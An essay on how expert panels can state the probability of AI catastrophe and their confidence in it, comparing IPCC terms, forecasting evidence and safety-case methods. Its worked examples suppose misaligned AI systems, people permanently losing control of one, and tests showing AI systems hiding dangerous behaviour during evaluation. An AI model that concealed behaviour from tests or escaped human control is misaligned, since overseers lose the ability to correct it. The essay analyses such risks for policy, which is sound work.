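One proposal from within AI safety is to adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, at least in papers and statements for the public. AI safety and climate science are both controversial, and a lot of the disagreement comes from people who are honestly confused about what researchers are claiming. The IPCC's terms have been used and revised for decades, and it would help readers if the same word meant the same thing in both fields.

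AI researchers sometimes need to distinguish between more extreme probabilities than the IPCC's scale allows. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it would describe both a 1 in 110 chance of extinction and a 1 in a million chance. The proposal favours numbers for such cases. A reader of the proposal suggested printing the range or estimate in brackets after every term, so that nobody has to look it up. The experiments on readers strongly support that suggestion, since people rarely consult a table of definitions.

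However, the proposal covers only likelihood, while the IPCC's system also covers confidence. IPCC authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high. If AI researchers wrote "unlikely (10%)" about extinction, a reader who knew the climate reports might therefore infer strong evidence that doesn't exist.

### The case against using these probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the fullest argument against using the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people based on such forecasts, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise or for private decisions. Kapoor later helped write the 2026 international report.

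Their argument starts from what a government owes its citizens. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for their evidence, because the number alone is no reason to believe them. Likewise, they argue, a government that wants to stop companies from openly releasing AI models has to justify the restriction to those who lose out, and it should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Applied strictly, that principle would also rule out much of pandemic and defence policy, which depends on disputed forecasts. It is most persuasive for very restrictive measures.

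A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases. Insurers do this with drivers, and choosing a different set of past accidents might change their estimate by only about 20%. Predicting a country's exit from the euro is harder, but forecasters can look at other failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

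This is true of the argument as a whole but less true of its separate steps. Companies have released products they knew to be unsafe, and governments have responded to disasters. Carlsmith and Soares were arguing about such government responses when they compared nuclear accidents with COVID-19. These cases are evidence about the steps, though they won't produce a precise figure.

The other way to justify a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear tests helps them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI development and government policy will unfold.

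Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament in late 2022 that they consider the best exercise of its kind. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
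| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A fairly worried AI expert's estimate of the risk is at least 100 times that of a fairly relaxed superforecaster, and few participants changed their minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons, they found ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might wipe out humanity by accident while cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

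A spread like that is a very good reason to have low confidence in the estimates, but a weaker reason to discard them. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction is about 1 in 260, which most governments would find alarming if they believed it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that figure could still be far too high.

### Can a track record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimate of AI extinction risk, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to such a different subject. They also argue that overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another is equally good but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts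 to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

That conclusion is too strong. Their calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions and that we compare their average scores. If both answer the same questions, most of the random variation cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under the first rule. A simpler check needs far fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen. The chance that none happens is:

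0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

So if none of the 300 events happened, we would have good reason to think the forecaster overestimates small risks. This check would be harder to run on events decades away, and it would not show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI. Their objection about unfamiliar subjects is therefore much stronger than their mathematical one.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats a similar problem as unsolved. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly the systems' performance declines as questions become more unusual.

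### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of her range, because a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast for something that then happens.

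The point about scoring is weaker than the point about who becomes a forecaster. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting the weighted average of the probabilities they find credible. A forecaster who gives 90% of the weight to a probability of zero and 10% to a probability of 20% would report 2%. That may look high when she finds zero the most credible, but it is the right number for weighing costs and benefits.

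They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for a debate about legislation, but a minister cannot use it to judge whether the true risk is above or below the published figures.

### What should a government do without the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials misuse probability estimates of AI risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then treat as vague fears again. To someone who does take the numbers literally, even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify almost any measure.

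The essay recommends policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and it rejects restrictions on AI development, arguing that they would probably increase the risk. One reader pointed out in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be sure that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high.

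This reply is strong because a government's decision implies an estimate even if nobody writes one down. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a £100 billion disaster. On a simple comparison of costs, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A minister who rejects the safeguard because the probability is unknown is acting as if that probability were below 1%.

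Another reader noted that a forecast already includes whatever people will do about the danger. If we were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be about 0%, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. With AI, it is hard even to define "no precautions", since companies want their products to follow instructions anyway. The reader concluded that probabilities were useless here, but a more modest conclusion is that officials should ask for the risk with and without a particular policy. Alexander lists such conditional forecasts among the tasks at which AI forecasting systems are still unproven.

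The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a person's degree of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular probabilities lack the justification a government needs.

They connect that complaint to Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts of confidence and say that AI extinction forecasts do badly on two of them, reliable evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion. The third part, how much further study might change the estimate, is a problem for them. They argue that there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI extinction. If so, a government gains less by waiting for better estimates, and poor evidence is a weaker reason for delay.

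### How good have forecasts about AI been?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, because the outcomes are known within a few years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of such forecasts and found that most were too cautious. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

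Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

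These results count against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. They wrote that anyone who gives the extinction estimates any weight should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', but the superforecasters predicted the pace of AI less accurately than the experts did. They also suspected that forecasters lean towards dramatic views of AI, but most leaned the other way on these questions.

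The results are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. They mostly concern the early steps of Carlsmith's argument, but he and the superforecasters disagreed mainly about the later steps. No one has been able to score forecasts about those later steps. The misses are also less independent than they look, because revenue and test scores all depend on how fast AI improves. Someone who misjudged the pace of improvement would get many questions wrong.

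Other forecasts were accurate or too high. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario of very rapid progress. They later revised the figure to about 75%.

### How good are officials at judging probabilities?

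Officials who distrust the experts' numbers may rely on their own intuition, which could be worse. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners to estimate the chance that statements were true, collecting 63,130 judgements in total. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

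Statements that officials rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when officials answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each answer by the square of its distance from the truth, so lower scores are better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% did worse than 0.25. The statements officials rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. A randomly chosen group who first spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. This was a real improvement for so little effort, but still worse than always answering 50%.

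These were quick survey answers, and official assessments can be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were not certain enough. A reviewed report might also give better probabilities than a researcher's social media post, but the studies used different people and questions, so they can't show that review improved the forecasts.

Friedman advises officials to treat things they think are unlikely as having a probability closer to 40% than 10%. Applying this advice to AI extinction would be a mistake. Raising low estimates usually helped in his surveys because many of the statements were true, but doing the same for events that almost never happen would make forecasts much worse. His warning about certainty does apply to AI, so an official who is sure that an AI catastrophe is impossible deserves as much suspicion as an activist who is sure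 it will happen.

Friedman also asked some questions in two opposite forms, such as whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram and whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The average probabilities for the two forms added up to 110% instead of 100%. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Anyone who surveys experts could therefore ask one group for the chance that humanity loses control of AI and another for the chance that humanity keeps control, then check whether the average answers add up to 100%.

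### What numbers do to readers and writers

Some experts avoid numbers because they fear that admitting their uncertainty would lose the public's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using five experiments with 5,780 participants, including readers of the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range. However, the experiments concerned facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, where a range can come from data. A range for the probability of human extinction from AI would come from disagreement among experts, and readers might trust it less.

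*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. People who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than people who read them as words, and more open to gathering information first. These findings contradict another common fear, noted in the paper's earlier version, *How Quantifying Probability Assessments Influences Analysis and Decision Making* (2015), that numbers make decision-makers overconfident and too ready to act.

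It isn't clear which way this would push a decision about AI, because a minister might see either approving a powerful new model or banning it as the risky action. The greater interest in gathering information is easier to apply, and it would be useful wherever tests or investigations could improve the estimate before the decision is made.

When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were already poor at it. But people can be overconfident in words too. In Friedman's later study, statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. If a report publishes probabilities, its editors should therefore check how well the contributing experts have estimated other things, or at least give them feedback and training before they start.

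## How could an AI risk argument be stated on both scales?

Suppose an expert panel has to tell a minister how probable an AI catastrophe is and how good the basis for that estimate is. The panel can give a range of probabilities for each step of the argument, state its confidence in each range, and multiply the ranges to get one for the conclusion. It has to judge its confidence in the conclusion separately, because it can't multiply confidence levels.

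### What six "likely" steps add up to

Words alone are a poor way to state a chain. If each of six steps is "likely" given the earlier ones, the probability of the conclusion depends on whose definition the reader uses:

| Definition of "likely" | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 66–100% | 0.66⁶ ≈ 8% | 1⁶ = 100% |
| US intelligence, 55–80% | 0.55⁶ ≈ 3% | 0.80⁶ ≈ 26% |

Under the IPCC's definition of "likely", the conclusion could be anything from "very unlikely" to "virtually certain". Under the American definition, it would be at most "unlikely", even though every step is "likely".

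Converting exact numbers into words also loses information. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. On the IPCC's scale, the two 65% and two 40% estimates are "about as likely as not", the 80% is "likely" and the 95% is "very likely". A reader who saw only those words, and knew the range each one covers, could work out only that the overall probability was between 0.7% and 19%.

### A puzzle about climate sensitivity

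Numbers solve that problem, but the panel still has to say how well supported they are. The IPCC's attempts to report both together have created a puzzle.

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC had high confidence that it was "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and medium confidence that it was "very unlikely" to be above 6°C. Readers might naturally conclude that scientists knew less about extreme warming than about moderate warming.

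But the first finding also limits the chance of extreme warming. If the range from 1.5°C to 4.5°C has a probability of at least 66%, all other outcomes, including warming above 6°C, have a combined probability of at most 34%. The IPCC therefore seems to have had high confidence in one claim about the chance of extreme warming and only medium confidence in another, so it is unclear which level a reader should use.

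Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend their 2018 proposal to assign confidence to a range of probabilities rather than to the outcome itself. For example, the IPCC could express high confidence that the chance of more than 6°C was at most about a third, and medium confidence that it was at most 10%. The two statements are compatible, and together they tell the reader more than either does alone.

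Wider ranges can be given with higher confidence because they are less likely to be wrong. Suppose the best-supported studies put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 2–10%, while weaker but credible studies go as high as 30% (these figures are invented). The IPCC might have medium confidence in a range that covers only the best-supported studies and high confidence in one that covers them all. Formally, each confidence level has its own set of probability distributions, and the set for a higher level contains the set for the level below. Findings about one quantity are consistent if a single family of nested sets could produce all of them.

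The IPCC sometimes gives a wider range so that it can have more confidence in it, as in its estimate of the warming caused by greenhouse gases. Nearly all experts can accept Hinton's range of 1–99% because it is so wide.

A confidence rating can also show progress when the range stays the same. The IPCC gave a range of 1.5–4.5°C for climate sensitivity in 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2013, although the research behind it grew a great deal.

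A published comment on the 2018 proposal advised against adopting it. In their reply, Bradley and colleagues blame opposition to trading precision for confidence on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. They also dispute the claim that their proposal requires one particular procedure for reaching confidence judgements, and note that the IPCC used a version of that procedure in its Sixth Assessment Report. A strict Bayesian would want the assessor to report a single distribution. That is reasonable for anyone weighing costs and benefits, since the calculation requires a single number. The panel can provide one by giving a best estimate as well as the ranges.

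### From one finding to a chain

The 2018 proposal concerns findings about a single quantity. The following table illustrates how the idea might extend to a three-step argument. All the figures are invented.

| Step, given the earlier steps | Best estimate | Medium-confidence range | High-confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2040, developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work | 85% | 80–90% | 60–95% |
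| 2. At least one such system is misaligned | 50% | 40–60% | 20–80% |
| 3. People permanently lose control of it | 30% | 20–40% | 5–60% |
| Product | 13% | 6–22% | 0.6–46% |

The low end of each product comes from multiplying the low ends of the three ranges, and the high end from multiplying the high ends. For the high-confidence ranges:

0.60 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.006

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.456

Multiplying the high-confidence ranges for the steps gives a range whose top is 76 times its bottom, even though none of the individual ranges looks absurdly wide. Most of this spread comes from step 3. If research narrowed that step's high-confidence range to 20–40%, the range for the product would narrow to 2.4–30%. Narrowing step 1 to 80–90% instead would only narrow it to 0.8–43%.

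Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, ask how findings in the IPCC's format could feed into a formal decision model. One simple way for a minister to use the two ranges is to demand more confidence when more is at stake. Suppose a testing rule is justified if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, and a total ban on advanced AI only if it is above 30%. The testing rule is then justified across the whole 6–22% range and nearly all of the wider one. The ban is not justified anywhere in the narrower range and is justified only in the upper part of the wider one, so a minister who wants a ban should look for better evidence about step 3.

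### Can confidence be multiplied?

The products of ranges in the bottom row of the table do not necessarily merit medium and high confidence. The IPCC's confidence levels have no numbers, so they can't be multiplied. The numbers the IPCC used before 2010 would not help much, because the result depends on how the findings' errors are related. "High confidence" then meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. Six such findings would all be right only 26% of the time if their errors were independent, which is well below the old figure for medium confidence. If the six relied on the same experts and tests, they might all be right or wrong together, and the figure could be close to 80%.

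The conclusion may deserve less confidence than any of its steps. A panel can think that each range is probably sound and still doubt that all of them are. It also has to trust that the steps fit together, for example that the estimate for step 3 assumes the first two steps and that no necessary step is missing. Specialists in AI training may largely agree about step 2, and specialists in government may largely agree about how ministers handle emergencies, but nobody has studied an emergency caused by a misaligned AI system.

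Multiplying the ends of the ranges does build in some caution, because the product reaches its lowest value only if every step is at its lowest. If the right figure for step 1 were 75%, outside its medium-confidence range, and the other two best estimates were correct, the total would be 11%, still well within 6–22%. This gives less protection if the steps share a cause. If alignment is hard and institutions are weak for related reasons, for example, several steps could easily be near the top of their ranges at once.

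Giving the conclusion the same confidence level as the argument's weakest step can overstate confidence, because an argument with five doubtful steps gets the same rating as an argument with one. This shortcut does stop an author from hiding a guess among well-supported claims, and it often shows an official where more evidence would help.

It can also be too harsh. Suppose experts had high confidence that step 1 had at most a 1% chance of happening. They could then have high confidence that the whole chain had at most a 1% chance, even if they knew nothing about steps 2 and 3.

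### What safety engineers have tried

Engineers face a similar problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as a railway or an oil rig is safe enough to operate. They have spent decades looking for ways to calculate how doubts about parts of an argument affect confidence in its conclusion.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried two of these methods on part of an argument about AI and cyberattacks. The claim was that a company would take its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. To do so it would have to detect the attack within a day, update its safety case within five days and shut the system down within one more. With the supporting assumptions, the argument had seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, the researchers needed about 99.3% confidence in each one:

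0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

Another method is to add up the doubts about each component, which gives a guaranteed minimum for overall confidence even when the components are related. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%, so the minimum is about 95%, almost the same as the answer from multiplication. But with illustrative confidence figures of 60–90% for the components, multiplication gave about 20%, while the doubts added up to more than 100% and the guaranteed minimum fell to zero. Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough safety case will tend to score lower because it contains more claims. Critics of multi-step AI risk estimates make much the same complaint.

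Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either method for general use, although both were originally theirs. They now choose a rule according to how the claims support the conclusion:

| How the claims work | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks of the same thing | Multiply the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% become 0.5% |
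| Separate hazards | Average the confidence, weighted by risk | 90% for the main hazard and 80% for a minor one give nearly 90% |
| Each claim depends on the one before | Multiply conditional probabilities | The shutdown argument |

An AI risk argument with necessary steps belongs in the last row, where multiplication is exact. Both papers use "confidence" to mean the probability that a claim is true, so the researchers can multiply it, but the IPCC would call it a likelihood. A safety case with 95% confidence in this sense could rest on excellent tests or on a guess.

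*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the IPCC's distinction. It divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. With *n* relevant observations, it is usually 2 ÷ (*n* + 2), so 18 observations leave an uncertainty of 0.10.

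In a worked example by Herd and colleagues, three pieces of evidence each have an uncertainty of 0.10, but the conclusion has an uncertainty of 0.21. Part of the increase comes from the links between claims. Even when the researchers assumed perfect evidence, the conclusion had an uncertainty of 0.14. The example illustrates how a conclusion can deserve less confidence than anything that supports it. The method would be hard to apply to AI catastrophe, because there are too few cases of governments responding to a misaligned AI system. The researchers also acknowledge that evidence is often not independent, and that users need a way to translate the results back into plain confidence levels.

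*Certus* (2025) describes a computer language that lets an engineer rate confidence in a piece of evidence with a word such as "high". The software treats the word as a fuzzy set, meaning one without sharp boundaries, and uses it to calculate confidence in the claims that the evidence supports. The result still depends on the rule for combining the words at each step.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA review of twelve earlier methods, found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. In one method, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that engineers had a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86%. Other methods let nineteen strong claims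 outweigh one very weak one.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their approach avoids these failures because reviewers must reject an argument with such a weak claim before they calculate anything. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't show that the numbers would be right. A panel could use these methods to find weak links in an AI risk argument, but it should not take its confidence level from them.

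### Which steps would earn a likelihood?

The IPCC's criteria A to F match what authors report to what scientists know. This is one plausible way to apply them to Carlsmith's six steps:

| Step | State of knowledge | Criterion | What the panel could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | Companies already sell systems that plan and carry out long tasks | E | A likelihood |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | Companies compete to make them more capable | E | A likelihood |
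| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | Probably harder, but nobody can say by how much | B | Confidence that they are harder |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | No past case, and estimates from 10% to 95% | A | Evidence and agreement |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | No past case, and estimates from 0.5% to 95% | A | Evidence and agreement |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Largely an ethical question | None | The values behind the judgement |

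Only the first two steps would qualify for a likelihood, and people now have the least reason to dispute those. Relying on expert judgement does not disqualify the other steps. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept it as a basis for a range (criterion D) or a probability (criterion E), but a probability also requires high confidence, and experts disagree far too much about steps 4 and 5 for that. A panel could report the experts' range for those steps under criterion D, but a minister would learn very little from a range of 0.5–95%.

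The same disagreement shows that the invented ranges in the three-step example are unrealistically narrow. Real assessors would struggle to justify even medium confidence that the probability of people losing control is 20–40%.

A panel that followed the criteria strictly would therefore give no probability for the conclusion. This would serve a minister poorly, because she still has to decide and would probably supply her own number. It would be better to give the number and state the low confidence beside it, an option that the people who drafted the IPCC's rules later accepted. Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors whose estimate depends heavily on an assumption to rate their confidence in that assumption. In step 5, one such assumption concerns whether a smaller disaster would come first and give governments a warning.

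### One brief, four ways

Suppose the panel did have enough evidence for the invented ranges. It thinks that the 6–22% range for the whole argument deserves only low confidence, one level below the steps, because all three estimates have to hold and nobody has seen the situation in step 3. It could report this to a minister as a single percentage:

> There is a 13% chance that people will permanently lose control of an AI system built by 2040.

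It could use only words:

> It is unlikely that people will permanently lose control of an AI system built by 2040, although considerable uncertainty remains.

It could put both scales in one sentence, as the IPCC often does:

> It is unlikely (0–33%) that people will permanently lose control of an AI system built by 2040 (low confidence).

Or it could separate the scales and show the reasoning:

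> There is about a 13% chance that people will permanently lose control of an AI system built by 2040, and about an 87% chance that they will not. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends on three judgements, the last of which is about a situation nobody has seen. Our best evidence points to a chance of 6–22%. We would have medium confidence only in a much wider range, from under 1% to 46%.

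| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work | 85% | 80–90% | Recent progress |
| At least one such system pursues goals nobody intended | 50% | 40–60% | Laboratory experiments |
| People permanently lose control of it | 30% | 20–40% | Responses to past disasters |
| All three | 13% | 6–22% | |

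> The total is lower than the figure for any one step because all three things have to happen. It excludes a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI, which we put at 5%. The chance of at least one of the two outcomes is 13–18%, depending on how likely they are to happen together. Successful trials of emergency shutdown procedures could lower the third figure to 10% and the total to 4%. If we found that AI systems were hiding dangerous behaviour during tests, the second figure could rise to 80% and the total to 20%. We expect results from both kinds of study within a year.

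The single percentage is easy to remember, and readers understand a probability more accurately when it is given as a number rather than a word. But the minister doesn't learn what the percentage is based on, and she may assume that experts agree more than they do.

The version in words is the worst of the four. Readers disagree widely about what "unlikely" means, and many take it as a sign that experts dispute the claim. An official who follows the American definition, 20–45%, would rule out the panel's estimate of 13%. "Considerable uncertainty" doesn't help, because it could describe the probability, the evidence or both.

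Putting both scales in one sentence fixes some of this, since a printed range helps readers. However, 0–33% is the definition of "unlikely", and the panel's own range is much narrower. The reader also can't tell which range the low confidence applies to. She might think the panel doubts that loss of control is unlikely, and conclude that it could well happen. When Kause and colleagues showed IPCC authors combinations of this kind, they gave probabilities closer to 50% when the confidence level was lower. US intelligence analysts are not allowed to combine the two scales in one sentence.

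The longest version fits the evidence best. It uses numbers, states the combined probability instead of leaving the reader to work it out, and gives specific reasons for the low confidence. Officers at the National War College could use that kind of detail, especially about whether further study would change the estimate. ODNI asks analysts for several of the same things: a main message at the start, alternative possibilities, the signs that would change a judgement, and a table where one would be clearer than text.

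Nobody has tested the whole brief on ministers, though, and separate sentences did not end the confusion in the US agencies. The wide range also lets a campaigner cite the panel for "up to 46%" and a company cite it for "possibly under 1%". Putting the best estimate first should make this selective quoting harder, but it won't prevent it.

The panel also has to choose whether its opening sentence gives only the chance of harm or the chance of safety as well. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider giving both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because people react differently to each. Barrett and colleagues would state only the chance of harm, since hearing the chance of safety may encourage people to take risks. The panel's job is to inform the minister without steering her, so it has better reason to give both.

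### Is the full version too long?

An adviser might object that no minister will read a table and four paragraphs about one risk among dozens. Some won't, and a brief that stays in the folder is worse than a percentage the minister remembers. But she doesn't need to read all of it. The first two paragraphs work on their own, and the panel can cut them further:

> There is about a 13% chance that people will permanently lose control of an AI system built by 2040. We have low confidence in that figure because nobody has seen how people would respond to such a system.

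This version takes 38 words, about twice as many as giving only the percentage. The rest is mainly for the minister's advisers, who will have to explain where the 13% came from or what another six months of research would achieve when she asks. The sentence about confidence has to stay at the top, because some people will read nothing else.

A visual summary could be even quicker to read. Barrett and colleagues propose one for executives that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a number. In their example, the first three look good but the number is low, and they expect this would rightly prompt questions. The panel could put a similar display above the text, as long as it labelled the number as a probability and not as "confidence".

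The panel also needs the full version only once. ODNI requires regular reports to note changes in their judgements but not to repeat what has stayed the same. Six months later, the minister might need to read only that the estimate has risen from 13% to 20% because tests showed AI systems hiding dangerous behaviour.
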